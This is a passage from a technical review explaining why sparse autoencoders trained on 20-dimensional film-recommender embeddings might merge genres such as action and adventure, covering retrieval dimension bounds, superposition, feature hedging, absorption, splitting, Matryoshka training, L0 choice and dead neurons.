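### How many top-ten lists fit in 20 dimensions

A different argument concerns which lists a recommender can produce. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) study search systems that represent each document and query as a vector and return the documents whose vectors have the highest dot products with the query's. Matrix factorization does the same with films and users. They ask how many dimensions such a system needs for every possible set of k items out of n to be the exact result of some query.

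They also require a margin γ, so that every item in the set scores at least 2γ higher than every item outside it. All vectors have length 1. The derivation, in terms of users and films, goes as follows:

- Take two different sets S and T of k films, with a film i that is only in S and a film j that is only in T.
- The user vector for S scores i above j by at least 2γ, and the user vector for T scores j above i by at least 2γ. Adding the two inequalities gives (u_S − u_T)·(v_i − v_j) ≥ 4γ.
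- Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so v_i − v_j has a length of at most 2. The two user vectors must then be at least 2γ apart.
- Balls of radius γ around all the user vectors therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ.
- In d dimensions, the large ball has (1 + 1/γ)^d times the volume of a small one, so there can be no more sets than that.

This gives the bound

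d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ).

MovieLens 1M has about 3,700 films, which can form about 10²⁹ different sets of ten. The natural logarithm of that number is 67.0. With a margin of 0.1, which Weller and colleagues describe as roughly standard in practice, the denominator is log 11, or 2.40. The quotient is 27.96, so the embedding needs at least 28 dimensions. Arviv and colleagues used 20, so no matter how they trained their matrix factorization, it could not have produced some sets of ten films at that margin.

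The conclusion depends heavily on the margin. At 20 dimensions, the formula permits margins up to about 0.036. With no minimum margin, 20 dimensions are enough to rank any ten films above all others, by an extension of the trick with the squared coordinate. Each film gets a different number t and the coordinates t, t², …, t²⁰. For ten films with the numbers t₁ to t₁₀, the expression −(t − t₁)²···(t − t₁₀)² is zero for those ten and negative for all others. This polynomial has degree 20, so it equals a dot product with the 20 coordinates plus a constant, which does not affect the ranking.

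Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, state the general result that with a cutoff fixed at zero, sets of k items need 2k + 1 dimensions, however many items there are. A top-ten list needs one dimension fewer because its cutoff can differ between users. They also show that such solutions are of little practical use because the construction guarantees only a minute margin, so a small change in an item's vector can change the list. For sets of ten, the best margin in any number of dimensions is about 0.16, and reaching a margin of that order takes a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(n/k). A margin of 0.1 is therefore quite demanding, but width still limits how robust the lists can be.

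Weller and colleagues also measured how many dimensions training needs in practice. They dropped the text model and adjusted the document and query vectors directly, using the correct answers, until every possible pair of documents was the top two for some query. For each width, they added documents until this failed. For all pairs from 100 documents, they needed more than 18 dimensions, although the bound gives only 4. The cubic curve that they fitted to their results,

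n = −10.53 + 4.03d + 0.052d² + 0.0037d³,

gives about 120 documents at d = 20. If film vectors behaved in the same way, a recommender with 20 dimensions could not return every pair of films from a catalogue of 3,700, let alone every set of ten.

This experiment probably overstates the difficulty for recommenders. It used InfoNCE, a loss that falls as relevant items score higher relative to all the others in the same comparison. Bangachev et al. found that a sigmoid loss, which treats each pair separately, worked with far fewer dimensions. Arviv et al. and Alfasi et al. both trained matrix factorization with a sigmoid-type loss.

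### Rankings and popularity

Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, count ordered lists instead of sets. With one dimension, a dot-product recommender can produce only two rankings of its items, one the reverse of the other, because each user's number determines whether high or low item numbers come first. With d dimensions and n items, it can produce at most n^min(K, 2d) different top-K lists.

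In their proof, each pair of films i and j defines a flat boundary through the origin, perpendicular to v_i − v_j, where users score both films equally. Users on opposite sides of the boundary rank the two films in opposite orders. Together, the boundaries for all pairs divide the space of users into regions, each with a single ranking. There are at most n^(2d) regions.

For 3,700 films and 20 dimensions, the bound allows about 10¹⁴³ of the roughly 10¹¹⁶⁰⁰ possible complete rankings. For top-ten lists, however, it gives 3,700¹⁰, which is slightly more than the number of possible ordered lists of ten. With 20 dimensions, the bound rules nothing out until the lists are longer than 40 films.

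Their experiments are more informative about what a narrow model loses. They trained matrix factorization models with widths from 64 to 4,096 on MovieLens 20M and on a large collection of songs, and from 8 to 512 on product reviews from the website Epinions. On all three datasets, the narrowest models favored popular items far more than wider ones did. Wider models also recommended more of the catalogue across all users, even where accuracy was nearly the same. A developer who chooses the width by accuracy alone may therefore choose a model that has lost many distinctions between less popular items.

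The loss can grow over time. Ohsaka and Togashi started with half of each user's data, recommended 50 items to each user, added the ones users had actually chosen, and retrained. On the film data, models with 128 and 256 dimensions did worse than one with 64 in the first round but better in later rounds. On the song data, the 64-dimension model kept collecting data on only a small part of the catalogue.

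They give a geometric reason for part of the bias. If nearly all users prefer a group of popular films to a group of obscure ones, those users' vectors are confined to a limited region. Any other film whose vector lies within a certain cone around the popular films then also outranks the obscure ones for all of these users. The cone grows as either group grows.

Ohsaka and Togashi's results suggest that a model with 20 dimensions would use much of its limited capacity for popularity. That would fit the popularity neurons that Arviv and colleagues found in both of their film recommenders. Less of the embedding's variation would then reflect differences such as that between action and adventure, especially among films that few people have seen. However, the film experiments did not go below 64 dimensions, and Ohsaka and Togashi did not examine genres.

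### Merging inside the recommender

If an embedding lacks room for two correlated concepts, the recommender may merge them before any autoencoder processes the data. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated this kind of merging in small networks that compress a list of known features into fewer numbers and then rebuild it. When there is room for only one of two correlated features a and b, the network stores their combination (a + b)/√2 and drops the difference (a − b)/√2. An autoencoder with too few neurons can also merge concepts that the embedding keeps separate, but that is a different fault.

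A model with only one dimension for both "action" and "adventure" can keep more of their variance by storing their combination than by storing one of them alone. Suppose that each has a variance of 1 across films and that their correlation is 0.6. The combination then has a variance of 1.6 and the difference a variance of 0.4. A model that stores the combination loses 0.4 of the total variance of 2, or 20%. A model that stores action alone, and predicts adventure from it as well as it can, loses 0.64, or 32%.

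But storing action and adventure as a single value erases the distinction between them. If each genre counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, a pure action film and a pure adventure film are both stored as 0.71, a film in both genres as 1.41, and a film in neither as 0. An autoencoder that receives 0.71 in both cases must respond identically, however many neurons it has. A neuron for "action or adventure" would then accurately reflect the information the recommender stores, and a clean neuron for each genre would be impossible.

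In these experiments, correlation alone did not cause merging. Elhage and colleagues found that networks tend to give correlated features perpendicular directions when there are enough dimensions. When there are too few for that, networks place the features side by side, and they merge them only when there are fewer dimensions still. In one experiment, 20 features in two correlated groups of ten shared ten dimensions. The network kept the ten features within each group nearly perpendicular, so the overlap was between features in different groups. If recommenders behaved this way, merged genres would be a sign of too few dimensions.

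Merging also depends on how common the features are. In another experiment, three pairs of features shared two dimensions, and the features in each pair were always active together but with independent strengths. When each feature was active on at most 5% of inputs, no pair merged. One pair merged at 5% to 15%, two at 15% to 20%, and all three at 25% to 50%. Film genres are often that common, such as crime and drama in the viewing data that Klenitskiy and colleagues used. However, the toy network had to fit three features into each dimension, while Arviv and colleagues had 20 dimensions for 18 genre labels.

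Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used more realistic correlations in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained networks to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia. Words that often occur together received overlapping directions, and the overlap helped because "December" is evidence for "Christmas". With 200 dimensions, the words formed distinct clusters by meaning. With 800, the clusters weakened, but they returned when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The matrix factorization of Alfasi and colleagues combines a narrow embedding with a similar penalty, so its related concepts may well overlap. However, overlapping directions can still be distinguishable, and 10,000 words in 200 dimensions is far more concepts per dimension than a few dozen genres in 20.

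Shi and colleagues conclude from such results that the arrangement depends on both the distribution of the features and the training objective. They also point out that when the model under study has itself merged features, this may look like a failure of the method used to find separate directions.

Their review gives another example of information that no autoencoder could recover. Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is active, a decoder with a ReLU recovers it perfectly, but when all three are equally active, their directions cancel. If the features were "western", "musical" and "comedy", a film that was all three would have the same embedding as a film that was none of them. A shortage of dimensions therefore affects films with several genres the most.

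A neuron that responds to several features is not proof that the embedding has too few dimensions. Shi and colleagues describe networks with enough dimensions for every feature in which some neurons still respond to several. Random starting weights had assigned those features to the same neuron, and a penalty that favours sparse activity kept them there.

### Room for a few dozen genres

The bounds on lists cover every possible set of films, and almost all of these sets would interest no one. A neuron for adventure has to pick out one particular set. Even the recommender has to produce far fewer lists than the bounds cover. MovieLens 1M has about 6,000 users, and the volume argument works for any collection of different lists of the same length. If every user had a different top ten, the bound at a margin of 0.1 would fall from 28 dimensions to 4.

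For genres, it makes more sense to treat each film vector as the query and each genre's direction as a document. Suppose that for every set of three of the 18 labels, some film has exactly those three. There are 816 such sets, and the bound at the same margin is 3 dimensions.

The result that Bangachev and colleagues cite for zero cutoffs gives a sufficient number of dimensions as well as a lower bound. If no film has more than k labels, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for an arrangement in which one neuron per label fires on exactly the right films, however many films and labels there are. With 20 dimensions, films could have up to nine labels each. The gaps might again be minute, so the result does not guarantee that trained embeddings will have such an arrangement.

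The free-vector experiment gives a more practical estimate. Using one of the 20 dimensions as a cutoff for each film leaves 19, and at d = 19 the curve from Weller and colleagues gives about 110 labels, with a film for every pair of labels. For 18 labels, about eight dimensions would be enough. Twenty dimensions therefore appear ample for film genres, even though the same experiment makes them appear far too few for returning arbitrary pairs of films.

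A recommender won't necessarily use the available room in this way. In search, too, models often do worse than the geometry allows. Weller and colleagues wrote a simple test called LIMIT, with documents that state what people like and queries such as "who likes apples". Even leading embedding models did badly on it. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) reports that later studies attributed the difficulty mainly to failures of learning rather than to geometry. The paper adds that models often perform far below what the arrangement of the document vectors would support on realistic search benchmarks.

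The film embeddings also contain more genre information than a simple shortage of dimensions would suggest. In the matrix factorization of Arviv and colleagues, the top 50 films for the science fiction neuron all have the right label, as they do for the horror and comedy neurons. The action neuron is much less pure, although it takes the same 20 numbers as input. (A neuron with a pure top 50 may still fire weakly on many films outside its genre.) In the neural recommender, which has the same width, the purity of the science fiction neuron drops to 64%. That model also lacks general action and adventure neurons, even though the bounds on lists do not apply to it, because it does not rank films by a dot product. The synthetic shoppers of Kozaczuk and colleagues, with far more types than dimensions, are further evidence against a simple shortage.

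It is still plausible that stronger patterns in viewing take up all the dimensions, leaving none for weaker ones. Matrix factorization fitted to a complete table by least squares keeps the d directions along which viewing varies most, and training with sampled pairs tends to do something similar. Horror may have a clean neuron because its audience is distinctive enough to account for one of the strongest directions. The difference between action and adventure may be real but weaker than 20 others, such as popularity, decade and the taste for children's films. In that case, an embedding with more dimensions would recover it.

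## Second explanation: the autoencoder has too few neurons

An autoencoder can merge action and adventure even if the embedding it was trained on keeps them apart. Arviv and colleagues gave their film autoencoder 22 neurons, which had to cover 18 genres as well as decades, popularity and anything else that affects viewing. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that when an autoencoder has too few neurons, the loss favours feature hedging, in which a neuron for one concept also takes on part of a correlated concept that has no neuron of its own. Even the most important concepts may therefore not get a clean neuron each.

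### One neuron for two concepts

The simplest case has two concepts, A and B, and an autoencoder with one neuron. Each concept has a direction of length 1 in the embedding, and the two directions are at right angles, so the embedding separates the concepts perfectly. B never occurs without A, as "superhero film" might never occur without "action". A occurs alone in 30% of inputs, both concepts occur in 10%, and neither occurs in 60%.

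Suppose the weights are tied, meaning that the encoder and decoder use the same direction l, also of length 1. There is no threshold, offset or sparsity penalty. The neuron's activation on an input x is l·x, the reconstruction is (l·x)l, and the squared error is ‖x‖² − (l·x)². Only the last term depends on l, so training maximises the average of (l·x)². This average equals lᵀMl, where M is the second-moment matrix, which holds the average products of the coordinates. With one coordinate along A and one along B:

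- A and A: 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4
- A and B: 0.1
- B and B: 0.1

The best direction l is the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue. The eigenvalues solve λ² − 0.5λ + 0.03 = 0, which gives 0.430 and 0.070. If l = (a, b), the first row of Ml = 0.430·l is 0.4a + 0.1b = 0.430a, so b is 0.303 times a. Scaled to length 1, l is (0.957, 0.290). The neuron's direction is about 17 degrees from A and has a cosine of 0.29 with B.

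| Input | Share of inputs | Squared error, neuron = A | Squared error, best neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.3 | 0 | 0.084 |
| A and B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.445 |
| Neither | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.100 | 0.070 |

The mixed neuron makes a small error on the common inputs but greatly reduces the error on the rare ones. If A occurs alone with probability 0.1 and together with B with probability 0.3, the best neuron lies 40 degrees from A, almost midway between A and B. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for both sets of probabilities and each time found a single minimum, which lay between the two concepts. Adding a sparsity penalty did not move the minimum.

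Hedging also affects labels. The mixed neuron's activation is 0.96 on A alone and 1.25 on A with B. It fires on exactly the inputs that contain A, but those that also contain B rank highest. Someone who reads only the top items would probably label the neuron "superhero films" and find perfect purity, although three quarters of the films that activate it have no superheroes.

### Independent, correlated and anti-correlated concepts

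Chanin and colleagues also trained one-neuron autoencoders with an offset on artificial data, in which A was present in 25% of inputs. When B was independent of A and present in 20%, the neuron learned A alone, and the offset learned B at a strength of 0.2, its average. Including B in the neuron therefore helps only if B is more common, or less common, with A than without it. Without an offset, even independent concepts would mix, because they sometimes coincide by chance.

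When B occurred in 20% of the inputs with A and in no others, the neuron's cosine with B was about a quarter of its cosine with A. The eigenvector calculation gives 0.24. When B occurred in 20% of inputs with A and 10% of those without, which is closer to the case of action and adventure, a weak sparsity penalty led to mixing, but one 100 times as strong prevented it. This is because a neuron that contains some of B also fires on B alone, and this extra activity adds to the penalty.

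When the two frequencies were swapped, so that B was rarer with A than without it, the neuron took on a negative share of B. A stronger penalty did not help, because a negative share never makes a neuron fire more often. In the same way, a horror neuron might take on a negative share of "children's film" and fire less on the few horror films made for children.

When the researchers then gave the autoencoder a second neuron, it recovered both concepts exactly, whether they were positively or negatively correlated, and even with the weak penalty. The shortage of neurons therefore caused the mixing, at least in these cases.

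### Hedging in a language model

Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model, so Chanin and colleagues measured a side effect. If a neuron contains part of a concept that lacks its own neuron, that part should shrink once the concept gets one. Their measure, the hedging degree, works as follows:

1. Train an autoencoder, then make a copy with 64 extra neurons.
2. Train both versions further on the same text, so that any difference between them comes from the extra neurons.
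3. For each old neuron, take the difference between its decoder directions in the two versions, and measure how much of this difference lies in the space spanned by the 64 new directions.
4. Subtract the same quantity for 64 random directions, and average over the old neurons.

They applied it to Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google whose internal vectors have 2,304 numbers, using autoencoders with 128 to 65,536 neurons. Hedging was by far the worst in narrow autoencoders, especially those with 4,096 neurons or fewer. It fell steeply as they added neurons but never reached zero.

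They also examined a single neuron added to an autoencoder with 8,192 neurons. It came to fire on links to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. The old neuron that lost the largest share of the new direction responds to "rel", a piece of HTML code that web pages use mainly to link such files. Since "rel" can also introduce other kinds of file, the two concepts are nested roughly as the theory requires.

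### Hedging with 20 dimensions

The eigenvector calculation needs only two dimensions and does not depend on the width of the embedding, but the measurements are harder to transfer. Autoencoders with as many neurons per dimension as the 22 on film embeddings would have about 2,500 neurons on Gemma-2-2b, well within the range where hedging is strong. However, a language model represents far more concepts than a film recommender does, so the same ratio may leave the film autoencoders less short of neurons.

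The hedging degree would also fail on film embeddings if applied unchanged. In 20 dimensions, 64 directions span the whole space, whether they are new or random, so the subtraction would always give zero. Adding one neuron at a time would avoid this.

The directions of real concepts in a narrow embedding are also unlikely to be perpendicular. Suppose A and B have a cosine of 0.9, with the same probabilities as before. The best single neuron then leaves an average error of only 0.008, compared with 0.070 for perpendicular directions. A second neuron for this pair could therefore lower the loss by at most 0.008, and using that neuron elsewhere would probably lower the loss more. Genres with similar vectors are the most likely to share a neuron, even where a classifier trained on labels could tell them apart.

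Hedging is a plausible explanation for the impure action neuron that Arviv and colleagues found. But it doesn't explain the weak adventure neuron that Klenitskiy and colleagues found very well, because their autoencoder had more neurons than it needed.

### Absorption and splitting

Larger autoencoders have a different fault. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a neuron that fires on most words beginning with S but not on others, such as "short". A second neuron, specific to "short", fires instead and also supplies the "starts with S" direction. They call this effect "feature absorption".

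The cause is the sparsity penalty. For A and B from the first example, an autoencoder with two neurons has encoder directions A − δB and B, and decoder directions A and B + δA, where δ is between 0 and 1.

- On A alone, the activations are 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is A.
- On A with B, the activations are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is (1 − δ)A + B + δA, which is A + B.

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the average total activity is 0.3 + 0.1·(2 − δ), or 0.5 − 0.1δ. The penalty therefore pushes δ to 1, where the neuron for A is silent whenever B is present. (If every decoder direction must have length 1, the second neuron has to fire more strongly, but total activity still falls from 0.50 to 0.44.)

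The nesting does not have to be perfect. In another artificial example, 95% of the occurrences of B coincided with A. The neuron for A still fired on inputs containing both A and B, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

In Gemma-2-2b, the "short" neuron's direction has about a fifth of the main neuron's cosine with "starts with S", but the neuron fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, the neuron no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in larger autoencoders and in sparser ones.

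Feature splitting is milder. A neuron for words that begin with L in a small autoencoder may become two in a larger one, for "L" and "l". The two neurons still cover the same words, but no single neuron stands for the general concept. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives examples at several dictionary sizes for a small transformer trained on children's stories. In an autoencoder with 300 neurons, one neuron fires on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In one with 1,000, the corresponding neuron no longer fires on "Lily", which has its own neuron.

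Bussmann and colleagues describe a related fault, feature composition, in which one neuron represents a combination such as "red triangle", so separate neurons for "red" and "triangle" don't need to activate. The neurons that Arviv and colleagues found for 1990s action, 1990s comedy and 1990s drama look like compositions. If they are, compositions can form even in a dictionary of 22 neurons.

| | Hedging | Absorption | Splitting |
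|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | a neuron contains part of another concept | a general neuron has exceptions | several narrow neurons replace a general one |
| Part of the loss responsible | reconstruction error | sparsity penalty | sparsity penalty |
| Effect of more neurons | less of it | more of it | more of it |
| Encoder and decoder | both mixed alike | differ | may match |

No dictionary size avoids all three problems. An autoencoder with few neurons merges distinct concepts. As the number of neurons grows, the neuron for a general concept can miss some examples or be replaced by narrower neurons, so someone looking for an "action" neuron may find a dozen narrower ones. The best size also differs between concepts, because a common genre with many subgenres starts to split while a rare genre still lacks a neuron.

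Arviv and colleagues use "absorption" and "hedging" differently from the papers that introduced the terms. They describe absorption as the mixing of unrelated concepts in one neuron, and hedging as a fault of very large dictionaries in which several neurons capture the same factor. The original papers define absorption as gaps in a general neuron and hedging as a fault of small dictionaries. A reader who followed Arviv and colleagues' description would remove neurons to reduce hedging and make it worse.

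Their film autoencoder is also unlikely to show full absorption, because it has tied weights and absorption requires the encoder and decoder directions to differ. Tied weights do not prevent hedging, which affects both directions alike. Absorption fits the results of Klenitskiy and colleagues better. Their adventure neuron misses more than half of the adventure entries, and narrower neurons, such as the one for *Star Wars*, may fire for some of these instead. A simple test would be to check whether the adventure neuron is inactive where the *Star Wars* neuron fires. However, absorption would not explain the adventure neuron's correlation with the action label, because it causes missing activations rather than extra ones.

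### Matryoshka training

Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka autoencoder to prevent absorption. It works because the first group of neurons has to reconstruct the input on its own. In the two-neuron example, suppose the first group contains only the neuron for A. If that neuron is inactive on inputs that contain B, the first group cannot reconstruct those inputs at all, and its average error rises from 0.1 to 0.2. With λ = 0.1, absorption would reduce the activity penalty by only 0.01, which is less than the increase in error, so it would no longer lower the loss.

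They tested this on artificial data whose concepts formed a tree. The data had 20 dimensions, as many as the smallest film embeddings. A standard autoencoder absorbed the general concepts into the specific ones, while a Matryoshka autoencoder of the same size recovered the tree almost exactly. On Gemma-2-2b, the Matryoshka design sharply reduced absorption but made reconstruction slightly worse.

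But a small first group is an autoencoder with too few neurons. In the same example, the first group is the one-neuron autoencoder from the start of this section. Its neuron tilts 17 degrees towards B, which lowers the error from 0.100 to 0.070. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso conclude that Matryoshka training reduces absorption but increases hedging.

Hedging could also explain the clothing results of Alfasi and colleagues, who interpret the broad early neurons as general concepts that later neurons refine. Their first group has only five neurons to reconstruct 182,207 products, so hedging would lead each neuron to blend many correlated categories. A label such as "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry" fits such a blend as well as it fits a general concept. The shift from broad to narrow labels may also depend on the embedding width. About 20 directions are enough to span a 20-dimensional space, so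 later neurons can help mainly by firing more selectively, and the labels do begin to narrow at neuron 22. One trained autoencoder is not enough to confirm this.

Alfasi and colleagues trained a plain autoencoder for comparison. For 20 users, its top-ten lists overlapped with the nested autoencoder's by 87.5% on average. This overlap is only weak evidence of how either autoencoder divides the concepts among its neurons, so the comparison does not settle whether too few neurons is the explanation.

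Hedging adds a positive share of the specific concept to the general neuron's encoder, and absorption adds a negative share. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso therefore tried to make the two effects cancel by giving each group's error its own weight. In an artificial example with one general concept and three equally common specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave nearly perfect neurons. On Gemma-2-2b, they used five groups, from 128 to 32,768 neurons, and multiplied the weight by a constant factor at each step inwards. A factor of 0 gives a plain autoencoder, and a factor of 1 gives the standard Matryoshka version. A factor of about 0.75 did better than both on tests of whether single neurons match known concepts and on a measure of splitting. Higher factors did better on one test of how well neurons isolate a concept, which the researchers could not fully explain.

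The cancellation is only approximate when the specific concepts differ in frequency. When three specific concepts occurred in 2%, 20% and 50% of the general concept's cases, the best weight still left some absorption of the rarest and some hedging with the most common. Film subgenres probably differ in frequency at least as much. The loss that Alfasi and colleagues used already has a weight for each group, so they could test whether smaller weights on the early groups make the first 22 neurons more specific.

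*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training also does not guarantee the same useful neurons in every training run. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, built the hierarchy into the network instead, so that a specific neuron can fire only if its general neuron does. They report results on absorption and splitting that match or beat the best earlier ones. They also show that a neuron can fire only when another does without representing a more specific version of the same concept. For example, the specific neuron under a general neuron for times of day and weekdays fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", because the general neuron was weakly active on those words.

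### Too few active neurons

An autoencoder can mix concepts even when it has a neuron for each, if too few neurons can fire at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial embeddings of 20 numbers from five perpendicular concepts. Each concept was present in 40% of inputs, so the true L0, the average number of concepts present, was 2. Their autoencoder had five neurons and limited the average number active per input across a batch, so its L0 could be fractional.

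The autoencoder learned all five concepts with L0 set to 2 but failed to do so at 1.8, even though the researchers had started it at the correct solution. One concept was correlated with the other four, and the neuron for each of those four came to include part of it. When the researchers reversed the correlations, that part became negative. The reason is similar to the one for hedging. If a film has two concepts and only one neuron may fire, the reconstruction improves when that neuron also includes part of the second concept.

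In a larger example with 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11, the paper sets L0 to 5 and compares the trained autoencoder with one that has the correct directions. The correct one has a squared error of 4.88 and the trained one, with its mixed neurons, has 2.73, so anyone choosing between them by reconstruction error would reject the correct one. The paper also proves that when L0 is too low, the correct solution is not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from that solution wherever training starts.

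Too high an L0 also led to mixing, but many neurons remained correct, whereas too low an L0 affected every neuron. Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training gave the correct concepts, but raising it from 2 to 11 did not.

It is hard to say how much this matters in practice. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found somewhat more hedging at very low L0 in the tests on Gemma-2-2b, but the effect was minor compared with that of dictionary size. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that single neurons and small sets of neurons identified known concepts best at an L0 of around 200, well above the values common in published autoencoders.

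The right L0 for films is unknown. A film's vector may reflect only a few features, such as two genres, a decade, a language and a level of popularity, or it may reflect dozens of finer habits among viewers. The film autoencoders in the recommender studies range from eight active neurons (Wang and colleagues) to an average of 102 (Klenitskiy and colleagues). Either value could be wrong enough to blend action and adventure. A test that adds neurons but keeps L0 fixed would not detect this problem.

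One of Arviv and colleagues' penalties pushes every neuron towards the same average activity, which complicates this explanation. Drama is far more common than horror, so no single target suits both, and a neuron for a rare genre could get closer to the target by also responding to a second genre. Their ablation did not vary this penalty.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to check L0 without labels. Mixed neurons have overlapping decoder directions, so the average absolute cosine between directions should be lowest near the right L0. This was true in their artificial data, but for language models the curve was sometimes flat over a wide range, and they recommend the check mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. It is likely to be weaker still on small embeddings, because random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.18 in 20 dimensions, compared with 0.02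 in 2,304, and because related genres may overlap in the embedding itself.

### Which solutions are stable

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived conditions that any optimal set of neurons must meet in an idealised autoencoder, which has no encoder and can choose the activations freely. For two neurons that are each sometimes off, let z be the second neuron's activation and z̄ its average. The main condition is that the negative of the cosine between the two decoder directions must lie between the lowest and highest values of (z − z̄)/z̄ over all inputs on which the first neuron is off.

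If every superhero film is an action film, the superhero neuron is always off when the action neuron is off. The expression is then always −1, and the condition requires a cosine of 1, so the two neurons would have to share one direction. Separate neurons for a general concept and a specific case of it are therefore never stable, even if their directions are at right angles. Absorption and splitting both remove this instability by making the neurons mutually exclusive.

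Action and adventure overlap, but neither contains the other. Some adventure films have no action, so while the action neuron is off, the expression ranges from −1 to some positive value, and the theory allows a right angle or any positive cosine. The same is true with the genres swapped. The theory therefore doesn't require an autoencoder with enough neurons to merge them. It does predict a problem for "action" and "1990s action", which Arviv and colleagues found together, with one of them impure.

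A second condition applies to concepts that have no neuron. If "labrador" never occurs without "dog" and only "dog" has a neuron, that neuron must include part of the labrador direction, however different the two directions are. If the missing concept also varies substantially while the neuron is off, the autoencoder can keep it out of the neuron, and a strong sparsity penalty makes this easier. This agrees with the one-neuron experiments, in which a strong penalty prevented mixing for positively correlated concepts but not for nested ones.

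The theory also predicts how far splitting will go. Representing A + B with two perpendicular neurons takes a total activity of 2, but one neuron that points along A + B needs only 1.41. If there are enough neurons, total activity is therefore lower when every input that would activate two neurons has its own neuron instead. Dorrell shows that splitting can continue until each distinct direction in the data, measured from the offset, has a neuron. Language models produce far too many different vectors for this, but matrix factorization gives each film a single vector, so an autoencoder with about 3,700 neurons could have one for every film in MovieLens 1M. The neurons for single *Star Wars* films may be an early sign of this.

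Dorrell checked the main condition on an autoencoder for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and found no violations among 14 million pairs of neurons on the kind of text used in training. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a solution to be the best one. They also assume that training succeeds, but it may stop at a worse solution in which some neurons never fire.

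## How neurons are lost or duplicated during training

An autoencoder with 22 neurons may effectively have fewer, because some can stop firing during training and others can end up with the same direction. This could be called "neuron collapse", but the term has no settled meaning. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses "collapse" for a failure of reconstruction, and *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (2026) uses it for a loss of interpretability. *A survey on Variational Autoencoders from a GreenAI perspective* (2021) uses "variable collapse" for a network coming to ignore a hidden variable that contributes little. For shared neurons, two faults matter: dead neurons, which never fire, and neurons that duplicate one another.

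In neural collapse, a different phenomenon, the final-layer vectors of a trained classifier cluster tightly around their class averages. Vector quantization replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, and codebook collapse occurs when the model uses only a few of those entries. A recommender's embeddings can also collapse onto a few directions before anyone trains an autoencoder on them.

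### Why a silent neuron stays silent

Training changes a neuron only through the inputs on which it fires. For an input x with the error r = x − x̂, the gradient of the loss with respect to neuron j's row of W is

(λ − 2vⱼ·r)·x if the neuron's score is positive, and 0 otherwise,

where vⱼ is the neuron's direction in V. The gradient for vⱼ is −2hⱼr, which is also zero when the activation hⱼ is zero. A neuron with a negative score on every film therefore gets no correction from any of them. The third neuron in the toy example, whose weights and threshold term are all negative, would be dead from the start if every film had two positive coordinates.

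In that encoder, a neuron's score depends only on its own weights, so ordinary training will not normally revive a dead neuron. Many autoencoders first subtract a shared offset from the input. The errors of the live neurons keep changing this offset, which can slowly revive dead ones.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, explain why some autoencoders have almost no dead neurons while others with identical settings lose more than 70%. If the average embedding is long compared with the spread around it, a neuron that starts out pointing away from the average has a negative score on everything. They measure this with γ, the length of the average embedding divided by the length of the list of standard deviations. The expected share of neurons that ReLU silences at the start is

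Φ(−C/γ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C depends only on the number of inputs. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of neurons that were actually dead in this way.

For the roughly 3,700 films of MovieLens 1M, C is about 3.5. The formula predicts almost no dead neurons at γ = 1, about three out of 22 at γ = 3, and about five at γ = 5. It relies on approximations for high dimensions, so it is only a rough guide for embeddings with 20 dimensions. Arviv and colleagues do not report γ, but anyone with the embeddings could compute it in seconds.

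### Top-K and the activity penalty

With top-K, a neuron can also die if k other neurons outscore it on every film where its own score is positive, because it then never fires and gets no gradient. The higher-scoring neurons keep improving and may come to reconstruct the same films. Simon and colleagues found that neurons that die this way often revive once the higher-scoring neurons' activations fall. In their artificial data, this took about 200,000 training steps, while neurons with permanently negative scores recovered far more slowly.

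More neurons die when k, the number of neurons active per text, is smaller. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports results for autoencoders with 9,216 neurons trained on text embeddings from a Gemini model. With 256 active neurons per text, 4% of all neurons were dead, and with 64, 29% were dead.

Whether a neuron counts as dead also depends partly on how long researchers wait for it to fire. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), many apparently dead neurons still fired, but too rarely to be detected by the usual check. They were most common at low L0, especially in Matryoshka autoencoders. With a few thousand films, researchers can run the whole catalogue through the encoder and count how often each neuron fires.

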